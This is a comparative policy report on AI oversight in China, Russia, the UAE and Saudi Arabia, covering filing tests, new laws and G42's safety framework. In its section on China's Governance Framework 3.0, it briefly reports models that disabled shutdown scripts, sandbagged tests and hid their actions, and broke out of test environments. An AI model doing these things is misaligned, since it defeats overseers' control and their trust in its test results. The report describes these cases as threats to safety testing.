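The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer therefore doesn't have to file anything to train a model, use it internally for months or let its engineers run it as an agent. The exemption is reasonable for a rule concerned with public opinion, since a model used only inside the developer has no public audience, but it leaves a large gap for loss of control and theft of the weights, which can happen before release. OpenAI's "Critical" level does apply during development, though the company wrote that rule for itself.

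Open weights are a second gap. On the ordinary reading of the rules, publishing a model for download is not providing a service, so it needs no filing. Anyone who then hosts the model for the Chinese public must file. Most large Chinese developers also run their own chatbots, so officials will usually see some version of the model, but the filing rules give them no evident power to stop the release of the weights.

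The newest version of the government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, described below, acknowledges the dangers of open weights. Chinese developers counter that security teams can inspect open models, modify them and use them for defence, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes. Beijing seems to accept enough of this argument to let developers keep releasing open weights. Even the AI export controls that China introduced in autumn 2026 are "not the end of open weight", according to a brief listed in *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI.

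### The national standard behind the tests

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, is the fullest public guide to what is examined in a filing. The "T" marks it as recommended, so it is formally voluntary. But its stated purpose includes supporting filing, registration and testing, and a company that ignored it would be taking a risk with its application. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the whole procedure in English.

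The standard lists 31 types of risk in training data and in a model's answers:

| Group | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
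| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy |
| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine, finance and similar fields |

None of the 31 risks concerns a model's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out a cyberattack or evade human control. An answer about making a bomb could fall under terrorism, national security or the catch-all for illegal content. But the assessor checks the answer for forbidden content and has no instructions for finding out how much the model knows.

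For the main test, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each type of risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. These minimums total 1,130, which leaves the provider some freedom over the remaining 870. The provider must update the bank at least once a month. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the answers by hand, then repeat the process with software. In each round, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard applies this threshold to the model's output before any filtering.

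A separate test covers refusals. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, and assessors try at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid all political questions.

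The rules also cover training data. A provider may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 items from the training data, at least 96% must be acceptable. The provider must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

This is a real test with numbers that an outsider can check, and it is more specific about content control than much Western regulation. The companies that take the test also helped to write it. The roughly 40 drafting organisations include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax, alongside universities, CNCERT and a research institute of the police ministry. The companies' engineers know the technology, and standards bodies elsewhere also rely on companies, but company drafters had little reason to propose a test that their own models would fail. In its introduction,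 CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter provisions, because competition in China is fierce and models are replaced quickly.

### What 1,000 answers can show

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions and every answer is acceptable. Its true failure rate on such questions could still be above zero, since the sample may have missed the failures. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)^1000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.003, so at 95% confidence the failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%. For a service that answered ten million similar questions a day, this would allow up to 30,000 bad answers daily. (Real users mostly ask duller questions, so the actual number would probably be far lower.)

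The standard requires a pass rate of 90%, so a sample of 1,000 can contain 100 failures and still pass. By chance, a model with a true failure rate of 11%, which should fail, would pass about one such test in six.

A model can also meet the overall threshold while failing every question on one subject. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions in a bank are about terrorism, and a model fails all 50 but answers the rest acceptably. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of the terrorism questions, so the model would score about 97.5%. It might also pass the refusal test. If 20 of the 500 questions it should refuse are about terrorism, a sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. If the model refused all the others, it would refuse about 96% of the sample and usually pass. An official who tried the service by hand might well notice the fault, but the published thresholds don't guarantee that it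 will be found.

A tolerance of this kind makes sense for rudeness, bias or even most political offences, where one bad answer among many does limited damage, but much less so for severe harm. To show at 95% confidence that a model gives a dangerous answer less than once in 100,000 attempts, testers would need about 300,000 clean answers in a row. When testers evaluate dangerous capabilities, they therefore give the model tools, time and repeated attempts, and count even a single success, as happened with Kimi K3.

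### Where frontier risks do appear

Chinese documents discuss severe AI risks at some length, mainly outside the filing system. The central text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 and CNCERT released under the CAC's guidance. Version 2.0 covers weapons misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control, and includes a scheme for grading the severity of risks. Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats the framework as a guide to how China's policy community thinks and as a possible preview of standards and regulations.

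TC260 has since replaced it with *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, which covers the models' own behaviour in more depth. The framework cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to carry on with a task, and of others that recognised a test and deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done. In another case, models broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework treats such behaviour as a threat to safety testing.

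Version 3.0 also has a category for autonomous cyberattacks, in which an agent with a legitimate task forms the intention to attack a system and does so. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may fail to foresee or control the speed and direction of further progress. But its principles make promoting innovation the "first priority", and promise prompt action against risks to the public, national security and human survival.

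Other official signals are mixed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. It also reports that China's arms control white paper warned about AI and dual-use chemicals but left out other weapons risks and cyber misuse. A later Concordia AI brief reports that by September 2026 the regulator had itself flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biology as risks. State bodies have also started to build a safety benchmark for large models. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) mentions only data leaks and hallucinations as concerns, which are ordinary privacy and reliability faults.

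Ideas from the framework could still be added to the filing tests. Sheehan describes version 2.0's list of risks as a roadmap for new technical standards, many of them under a recently created TC260 working group on AI safety. The content standard began as a TC260 technical document in February 2024, became a national standard in April 2025 and took effect that November. If frontier risks are written into standards in the same way, the CAC could test for them without any new law.

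### Which of these rules bind

| Document | Does it bind companies? | What it adds on severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Yes | No specific duty |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Formally voluntary, but supports filing | None of its 31 risk types |
| Governance Framework 2.0 and 3.0 | No | A detailed list of dangers and recommended precautions |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Yes, as a whole | A state commitment to monitor AI risks |
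| Opinions on AI agents (May 2026) | Probably not by themselves | Policy direction on agents |
| Rules on AI companions (2026) | Yes | Deals with users' wellbeing, not frontier risks |

The framework is guidance, but in a television interview carried by 华侨网 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge a company. This may matter more in China than elsewhere, because a company that needs the CAC's approval for its next product has a reason to follow the CAC's advice even when nobody could fine it for refusing. But outsiders can't see this informal pressure, and officials can ease it without changing the rules.

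Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, a statute, took effect on 1 January 2026. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* describes them as supporting AI and expanding enforcement. The law's new article on AI commits the state to back research, build computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It doesn't require developers to test for dangerous capabilities or report the results, but it gives ministries a legal basis for imposing such duties later.

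Commentators disagree about whether the May 2026 opinions on AI agents are binding. Their legal form suggests that they are not, at least directly. In Chinese practice, "opinions" set a direction for ministries and local offices, while a penalty against a company must be based on a law, regulation or formal rule. Existing laws would still apply if an agent broke into a computer system. The opinions probably matter most as instructions to the officials who will write the next rules.

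The CAC seems to be deliberately holding off on binding rules for these risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that, after issuing its generative AI rules, the CAC avoided rushing into new binding law and kept its influence through TC260 and the yearly framework. Guidance is quick to revise, which is useful when models change every few months. Using guidance also lets the CAC avoid conflict with the ministries that want faster growth.

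### A softened draft and an unfinished law

The rules on AI companions show that even the CAC's binding proposals can change under pressure. They cover "anthropomorphic" services, in which a chatbot plays a friend or romantic partner. The CAC published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, to take effect on 15 July. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* found that the final text narrowed or clarified several provisions and was softer overall, but stricter on protecting children.

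Companies had the most obvious interest in narrower duties, since they would have paid for the broader ones, and the revision followed a period of public comment. The published texts don't show who asked for which change, and some clarifications may have just fixed bad drafting. Still, a regulator that could impose whatever it liked would have had little need to narrow the duties. The CAC kept its duties on minors and added to them, in an area where few companies would want to object in public. By the end of October, the new category had begun to appear in the filing notices, with one companion-type service among the 133 newly filed.

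China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped the explicit reference in 2025. Scholars have kept writing their own versions. The third group to do so, at Nanjing University, proposed a short "basic law" of principles that would leave the details to later regulations. Such a law could name a body to evaluate frontier models or keep the present division of powers.

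In November 2026, Chinese officials were planning legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, and regulation of important AI applications, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports. They were also preparing safety standards for AI systems from development to deployment, partly out of concern that AI could escape human control. The reports give no timetable. Standards for the development stage would cover models that the filing system now misses, if they bind companies and an agency is able to check compliance.

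## What does Russia's presidential AI commission oversee?

Russia's commission mainly oversees how quickly ministries, regions and companies adopt AI. Its mandate also covers threats from AI, and its members include the head of the FSB, the domestic security service. But it has no evident power to test a model or stop its release. A separate law, signed in July 2026, sets companies' duties, though its main purpose is to support Russian developers.

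### One headquarters, three tiers

On 19 November 2025 President Putin told the government and his own administration to create a headquarters for the AI industry. The digital ministry already had an analytical centre, but Putin thought it lacked the administrative resources to manage the industry, according to KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025). The new headquarters was to set tasks, get them done and check the results.

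Putin was worried about foreign influence. Bryanski (2025), in *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, reports that Putin called home-grown generative models vital to Russian sovereignty because language models can influence the views of entire nations. The economic target was for AI to add more than 11 trillion roubles to GDP by 2030.

Putin created the commission by decree on 26 February 2026. Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026) quotes the decree's stated aim, which is to make state policy more efficient in developing AI and introducing it into the economy, the social sphere and public administration. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* names the original co-chairs as Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, and Maxim Oreshkin, Putin's deputy chief of staff. FSB director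 Alexander Bortnikov and Defence Minister Andrei Belousov are members, as are the ministers of finance, economic development and digital development. Members from industry include German Gref, who runs Sberbank, the state-run bank behind the GigaChat model, and Tigran Khudaverdyan, a former Yandex executive who now advises the company's chief executive.

The decree requires the commission to analyse "key risks and threats" from AI and coordinate the response to them. The phrase could include cyberattacks and loss of control, but it could equally mean foreign propaganda. The commission is a coordinating body, not a regulator, since its job is to align federal agencies, the central bank and regional governments.

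A government subcommittee sits below the presidential commission, and the prime minister approved its membership on 6 March. KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* describes its work as more practical: choosing priority areas for AI, planning data centres, designing state support and developing criteria for Russian models. The FSB and the defence ministry have representatives there as well. At the third tier, regional commissions collect proposals and send them to Moscow. Putin's decree gave regional leaders until 1 June to set up these commissions. By November, 89 regions had them, a count that includes annexed Ukrainian territory, according to Moskva News Agency's *Комиссии по ИИ созданы в 89 регионах России*.

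Officials in this system have strong reasons to report progress. In 2025 Putin wanted the pace of AI adoption to become the most important indicator in the annual ranking of regions' digital transformation. In November 2026 the deputy prime minister now in charge gave regions that had completed less than 70% of their digital programmes a week to submit detailed plans. There seems to be no comparable target for finding faults in AI systems, so a regional official who delayed a project over a safety concern would probably only lower the region's ranking.

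### What the commission has discussed

The commission first met on 15 May 2026. According to the Kremlin's *Заседание Комиссии по вопросам развития технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2026), members discussed international cooperation, how to promote Russian AI in foreign markets, and a national plan for introducing AI between 2027 and 2030. They also said that products from Sberbank and Yandex were among the best in the world. The official account includes no safety item, but the FSB director is a member, and the commission may well discuss threats without disclosing it.

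The commission planned to meet again in June but did not do so until 15 July, a week after parliament passed the AI law. The Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) records that members reviewed proposals on introducing AI. Gref and Khudaverdyan attended, as did Tatyana Kim, who runs the online retailer Wildberries, which also has its own language model.

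Grigorenko then left the government for Sberbank. The bank's supervisory board approved him as a deputy chairman on 11 November, on Gref's proposal and subject to the central bank's agreement (Kommersant, *Набсовет Сбербанка одобрил назначение Дмитрия Григоренко зампредом правления*, 2026). Sberbank's press office had said in October that he would handle relations with federal and regional government and the use of AI in the public sector (Kondratyeva, *Григоренко займет должность зампредседателя правления Сбербанка*, 2026). On 26 November Putin removed him from the commission and made Dmitry Chernyshenko, another deputy prime minister, co-chair in his place (Balakirev, *Путин включил Чернышенко в состав комиссии по вопросам ИИ вместо Григоренко*, 2026). Grigorenko had therefore formally remained co-chair for two weeks after Sberbank's board approved him. Chernyshenko also took over the government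 subcommittee (Life.ru, *Путин изменил состав комиссии по ИИ*, 2026).

Grigorenko led the subcommittee that develops criteria for Russian models and promoted a law that offers state support to models meeting such criteria. He now works for Sberbank, which is likely to receive that support. This is a fairly plain example of a promoter-regulator conflict, although there is no evidence that he favoured Sberbank while in office.

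On the day he replaced Grigorenko, Putin also called for a new version of the national AI strategy, which runs to 2036. *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略* (Luan, 2026) lists four things he wanted done to promote Russian models: more digitised data to train them on, a page in mobile operating systems where users can choose them, conditions that speed up their adoption, and wider use of AI in research.

Elsewhere in the speech, Putin did call for rules on which steps AI agents may not take without human involvement, and he said that models were becoming more cunning and were trying to get around prohibitions (Balakirev, 2026, *Путин заявил о необходимости разграничений задач для ИИ и человека*). He also warned against excessive restrictions. His speech a year earlier had led to a new commission within 99 days, so rules on agents could follow quickly if he insists on them.

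### The law of July 2026

Putin signed Federal Law No. 243-FZ on 26 July 2026. The 13-article law covers only "large foundation models", meaning software that performs intellectual tasks at roughly human level or above, handles many kinds of task, serves as a basis for other software and has at least one billion parameters.

Parameters are a model's weights. At two bytes each, a billion of them take up two gigabytes, which fits on a phone. One of the Chinese models that Yandex builds on has 235 billion. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the definition excludes narrow tools such as recommendation systems. The definition does this reasonably well, but its parameter threshold is too low to separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

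The law creates two privileged categories, "sovereign" and "national" models. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out the conditions:

| Condition | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Russian public bodies or citizens without a second nationality control more than half the votes in the developer | Same |
| Origin | The developer controls every stage and can reproduce the whole process, including training | May contain foreign components, including other models, under an open-source licence |
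| Data | Stays in Russian-owned data centres in Russia | Same |
| Content | Conforms to Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | Same |

Developers who qualify can get state support and easier access to government data. They may also train on copyrighted works without the owner's permission if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is freely accessible. The government may restrict certain uses to sovereign or national models, but foreign models otherwise remain legal. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, expect the restriction to affect mainly state information systems, though the list of restricted uses could grow.

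The safety duties apply only to developers of sovereign and national models. These developers must take "organisational and technical measures" to secure the model, write rules for operating, updating and retiring it, and keep documentation good enough for others to assess its security. The law doesn't specify the measures. A company can avoid the duties by not applying for sovereign or national status, and even a much more capable foreign model is exempt. The duties therefore depend on whether a developer wants the state's help rather than on how dangerous its model is.

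The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The duties on developers, the copyright exemption and the rules on labelling AI-generated content follow on 1 March 2027. If the government reserves a sector for Russian models, systems already in use there by that date can keep running foreign models until 1 September 2032, as long as the data stay in Russia.

The digital ministry's position is not fully settled, although bne IntelliNews describes it as the sole regulator. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the law defines AI powers for the president, the government, federal agencies and the central bank. A draft government resolution would make the ministry the main regulator, according to Seamless Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). The law firm also found that the authorities had not yet set specific penalties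 for breaking the law.

### A voluntary check on values

Developers can choose whether to have a model's values checked. Testing laboratories will carry out the checks, and a positive finding will make state support available, including public contracts, according to BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026). A company can offer a chatbot to the Russian public without a check. But a developer that wants to sell to ministries has a strong reason to take part, and if the government reserves a sector for approved models, developers in that sector will have to.

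China requires a filing for most public chatbots, and the pass marks are public. The Russian law leaves the government to write the procedure. Grigorenko explained that officials wanted "to give Russian AI its own color".

This is content control, so a laboratory could approve a model that writes working attacks on hospital networks. The requirement to conform to Russian law might catch some dangerous behaviour, since hacking and making weapons are crimes. But the laboratories would have to test for it, and nothing announced so far suggests they will.

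Thotahewage and Tarasenko expected the first implementing rules in autumn 2026. By early December, little seems to have appeared beyond the draft resolution on the ministry's role and the August plan for the values check. That leaves less than three months to define the security measures before developers must take them.

### How the draft lost its restrictions

The March 2026 draft, whose title referred to the "principles of state regulation" of AI, covered the whole AI market. It included a category of "trusted models", detailed rules on liability for harm, and a ban on cross-border AI services. Some accounts also describe a register of trusted models and security testing involving the FSB, though neither Denuo nor Pepeliaev Group mentions an FSB role. The testing would probably have focused more on data leaks and hidden access than on whether models could help with weapons, but it would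 have required models to be tested by the state before use in sensitive systems.

Both companies and lawyers objected to the draft. The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, an advisory body of jurists, complained that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. These complaints help explain why the drafters dropped the provisions on liability and on ownership of AI-generated works, but not why they dropped the trusted models.

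Grigorenko said in June that government officials had revised the bill in light of companies' proposals and that the emphasis was now on supporting Russian models (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Правкомиссия одобрила законопроект о поддержке искусственного интеллекта*, 2026). The new title referred to support for "the development of artificial intelligence technologies", and labelling became optional for users. The lower house passed the bill at first reading on 7 July (Vedomosti, *Госдума одобрила в первом чтении законопроект о развитии технологий ИИ*, 2026) and at third reading the next day. On the day of the first reading, Grigorenko told state television that the bill contained no restrictions or bans and was a framework for later regulation (Kashevarova, *Григоренко объяснил, зачем в России принимают закон об ИИ*, 2026).

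Parliament took the bill from first to third reading in a day, so it was hardly a veto player. Officials, jurists and companies had done the real bargaining earlier, much as the fragmented authoritarianism model would predict.

The rewriting could be read as a central state giving in to its industry. Sberbank and Yandex already had representatives on the commission, and the law's benefits suit large Russian developers well. Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch, complained that the bill was "fundamentally ignoring security issues" and would entrench a monopoly of those two firms. Her company sells security software and might have gained from stricter rules, but her description of the security provisions is fair, since the law contains three general duties and no specific tests.

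The other reading is that the government was sensibly restrained. Russian models are weak by world standards, and developers would have had to pay for compulsory tests for catastrophic capabilities just to show that their models can do less than a Chinese model anyone can download. A ban on cross-border services would also have cut Russian companies off from better tools. This argument is persuasive for a model as weak as GigaChat is now.

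However, such restraint would normally come with a trigger for stricter rules once models improve, and the law has none. Officials also showed little restraint over ownership, data storage or moral values. The final text looks more like a bargain, in which the state gave up rules that would have burdened its developers and kept those that served sovereignty and content control. The government could still change course quickly, because the law lets it fill in most of the details without going back to parliament.

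### Russian products, Chinese weights

Most of the leading Russian models start from Chinese ones. According to its documentation, Yandex began training from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models instead of from random numbers, which cut training time for its Alice AI model by about a factor of ten. bne IntelliNews reports that tests by Novaya Gazeta Europe traced the models of T-Bank and the phone company MTS to 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. GigaChat is the only one of the five that might count as sovereign, but its developers acknowledge that even it was inspired by DeepSeek V3.

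The national model category allows for this dependence. Denuo gives Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of open models that a company could use to build a national model. A product whose abilities come largely from Alibaba's Qwen could therefore receive Russian state support and be used in Russian ministries, as long as a Russian company controls it and it passes the values check.

The dependence is unlikely to end soon. Russian companies together have $1.5–2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware, while four American companies expect to make at least $635 billion in capital investments in 2026, though not all of it for AI. Russia's data centres have a combined capacity of 1.2–1.7 gigawatts, about the same as a single xAI site near Memphis. Sanctions block the best chips, and grey-market imports have fallen from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Chinese chipmakers serve their domestic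 customers first.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the commission's view that Sberbank and Yandex make some of the world's best AI products. A press release is weak evidence of what members say in private. Still, an exiled newspaper published the unflattering tests, which is roughly what one would expect if officials are reluctant to report bad news to their superiors.

Putin said on 26 November that Russia must itself set the requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of its foundation models, according to RT's *Путин* (2026). Russian officials can control where a model built on Qwen runs, who owns it, which state systems use it and, to some extent, how it answers. They had no influence over Qwen's training, and they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a more dangerous successor or a Russian user from downloading it.

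A Russian laboratory could still examine the published weights of any open Chinese model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, before a ministry adopted it. This would take far fewer specialists and far less computing power than training a frontier model. The July law doesn't require such a test, and the commission has not announced one.

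## How do the UAE and Saudi Arabia supervise AI that their own state companies build?

In both states, the same person heads the supervising body and chairs the company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed chairs Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC) and the technology group G42. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the board of the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) and also chairs HUMAIN, an AI company under the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The most detailed published safety rules for Gulf models are those G42 wrote for itself. The US Commerce Department has more power over both companies than any other outsider, because it decides whether they can have American chips.

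HUMAIN is more clearly a state company than G42, whose shareholders include both Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds, and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, is a government research body.

### One emirate's council

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own laws alongside the federal ones, and AIATC belongs to Abu Dhabi alone. According to Latham & Watkins' *AI in the UAE* (2025), Abu Dhabi's Law No. 3 of 2024 established the council in January 2024 to regulate and oversee AI projects, research, infrastructure and investment in the emirate. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, Tahnoun's brother, reconstituted it on 12 February 2025 and appointed new members. He is President of the UAE, but Akin's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025) notes that he acted as Ruler of Abu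 Dhabi.

AIATC therefore has no authority over a developer in Dubai. This matters less than it might because G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and the country's main AI university are all in Abu Dhabi.

| Body | Level | Role in AI | Reach over frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIATC | Abu Dhabi | Regulates and oversees projects, research, infrastructure and investment | Broad on paper, but with no known procedure for testing or blocking a model |
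| AI Office and Minister of State for AI | Federal | Sets strategy, coordinates national initiatives | Mostly guidance |
| UAE Council for AI | Federal | Oversees the use of AI in government departments and education, proposes policies | Advisory |
| Cyber Security Council | Federal | Sets minimum security requirements for AI systems | Protection of AI from attackers |
| Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority | Federal | Sets digital policy, oversees AI on government portals | Indirect |

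The federal council's main job is to promote AI. An official UAE Government page lists the council's tasks as creating an "AI-friendly ecosystem", encouraging research and speeding up adoption through public-private partnerships. The same page presents AIATC as part of Abu Dhabi's plan to become a world-leading hub for AI investment and talent. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the federal AI ministry as the company's overseer.

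One argument for putting Sheikh Tahnoun in charge of both the council and the company is that he could respond quickly to a serious cyber threat. As the UAE's national security adviser, he would probably hear about it early, and he could stop a G42 release with a phone call. Few officials in Washington or Brussels could act that fast. But this depends on his choosing to hold back a company that he chairs and that his country is counting on. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in October 2026 that the UAE could reinvent itself as an exporter of intelligence rather than energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). Peng was also among AIATC's first members in 2024. AIATC doesn't appear to have ever published a test of a G42 model or delayed a model's release. The theory of promoter-regulator conflict would predict this, but it could also be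 because G42's models were too weak to worry about.

### Charters, requirements and laws

The UAE's best-known AI document, the Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence, was issued in June 2024 and sets out 12 principles, including safety, transparency and human oversight. Latham & Watkins describe both the charter and the AI Office's 2022 ethics guide as non-binding, but add that a separate UAE policy makes adherence to such standards an enforcement priority. A company that depends on government contracts may well follow them even without a legal obligation.

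The National AI Security Policy, from the Cyber Security Council, is more demanding. The UAE Government describes it as a set of minimum security requirements for adopting AI. Organisations must keep an inventory of their AI systems, patch them, control access to training data, watch for attacks and report incidents. These steps would make it harder to steal a model's weights, which is part of frontier safety. But the policy is mainly about attacks on AI systems, so a developer could meet all of these requirements with a model that is highly capable of writing cyberattacks. The official summary includes no penalties or tests for dangerous capabilities, and it is unclear whether anyone could punish a private company under the policy alone.

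The rules that clearly bind are general laws that predate the current models:

- The 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime obliges IT systems, which would include AI, to prevent the spread of false information. It also requires protection against unauthorised access.
- The 2021 data protection law requires lawful handling of personal data and, on Latham & Watkins' reading, filters against unlawful output.
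- Civil law makes people liable for harm they cause through negligence, which could extend to a badly designed AI system.

In the UAE, as in China and Russia, content control has a firmer legal basis than frontier safety. Negligence law might apply to a developer whose model helped cause a disaster, but only after the disaster had happened.

The UAE can license dangerous technology. A 2023 Dubai law requires a licence to run an autonomous vehicle on the emirate's roads. The transport authority issues the licences, approves safety standards, chooses the routes and carries out technical inspections. Officials already knew how to inspect vehicles, and the harm from a bad one is easy to see. Neither is true of a language model that might help someone grow a pathogen. A 2018 federal law would let the Cabinet act quickly if it chose to, because it can grant interim licences for technologies that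 have no rules yet, though the law also lets it grant temporary exemptions.

### What G42 promised

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025, nine months after it signed the Seoul commitments. The Technology Innovation Institute, the government's laboratory, had not published a safety framework by the end of 2025.

The framework has two capability thresholds, which METR quotes in full. A model crosses the biological threshold if it enables someone with only an introductory knowledge of biology to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps to design new weapons that could do substantially more damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it can automate powerful attacks that could cause critical damage. Neither threshold is quantified, so G42 has to decide what counts as "powerful" or "critical".

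G42 tests its models in two stages. It starts with preliminary tests, using public benchmarks and some of its own. If a G42 model scores below an outside model that evaluators have found is definitively under the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is under it too. If the preliminary tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, G42 evaluates the model in depth. It promises to try hard to draw out the model's abilities, including by fine-tuning it, giving it tools and overcoming its refusals. It may also test models in Arabic or Hindi if they were built for those languages, which is a sensible precaution that English-language testers could easily overlook.

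The presumption is reasonable for a company behind the frontier. It saves effort on models less capable than something already public, and it becomes stricter as G42 catches up, because fewer outside models are both stronger than G42's and known to be harmless. But it works badly for specialised models. A model trained on laboratory data might do worse than an older general model on a broad biology benchmark and still be much better at one dangerous procedure. The framework does mention biological design tools, and states that there is less research on how to evaluate them.

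If a model needs more protection, G42 chooses from two scales with four levels each:

| Level | Against misuse of a released model | Against theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards, nothing special for catastrophic risks | Nothing special; open release is possible |
| 2 | Even a determined user can't reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Theft by a criminal, terrorist or state-sponsored group is highly unlikely |
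| 3 | Resists sophisticated attempts to misuse the model | Resists concerted attempts with state support |
| 4 | Resists concerted attempts with state support | Resists concerted attempts with state support |

G42's written descriptions of its top two levels of protection against theft are almost the same. For level 3, its online summary lists encryption and access controls that require more than one person, but for level 4 it lists only "maximum security measures".

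The stopping rule is clearer. G42 must restrict a model's release if it can't reach the required level of protection against misuse, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it can't reach the required level against theft. However, G42 plans to wait until a model reaches one of the present thresholds before it defines more advanced ones, with safeguards such as those at level 3. This implies that the present thresholds call for level 2 and that nothing yet triggers the two highest levels. G42 would therefore have to write its strictest rules when it already had a dangerous and valuable new model to sell.

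The framework also limits what G42 can publish. Once a model needs level 2 protection against theft, G42 can't put its weights online without defeating that protection. This could cause tension, because G42 has joined an alliance for open and secure AI that Nvidia started. Combs (2026), in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, quotes Peng as saying that "frontier open models are essential".

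### Who checks G42

A Frontier AI Governance Board was to oversee all this. Its members were four G42 executives (the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel), and nobody from outside the company had a vote. The board was to review models, investigate breaches and report serious ones to the company's executive leadership committee, which would also approve changes to the framework.

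G42 also promised an annual external review, but it describes the review's purpose inconsistently. Under the framework, reviewers check whether the document is adequate by comparing it with industry standards. In its press release, G42 said that the reviews would "ensure compliance". The difference matters because reviewers could find the rules adequate without checking whether the company followed them.

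Outside experts' comparisons of the framework with others have had mixed results. In the March 2025 edition of METR's comparison, it was one of only five frameworks out of 12 to contain all nine elements METR looked for, along with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. METR checked whether the elements were present but did not assess their quality.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged the whole industry more harshly. They scored the same 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. G42 scored 25% on the criterion of having a dedicated executive risk officer, because it mentions a similar role without describing it in detail. The median for this criterion was zero.

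SaferAI, which produced these scores, and METR both helped G42 develop the framework. Their help probably explains why the framework is more complete than one might expect from a company with little experience of frontier models. It also means that neither organisation is a fully independent judge of the framework, although SaferAI's low scores for the industry don't suggest much favouritism.

### Signs that G42 has used the framework

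The best evidence is the transparency report that G42 published in October 2025, eight months after the framework. The company had planned to set up its governance and basic security in the first six months, then expand its safeguards and testing over the next six. The report shows some progress. A Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee had taken over the board's role and had to approve frontier and other high-risk uses before release. Another committee could halt projects in extreme cases. G42 had also set up a repository to track every model from the design stage, and an outside firm ran an anonymous hotline for concerns. The company reported that 92% of its full-time employees had completed basic AI training.

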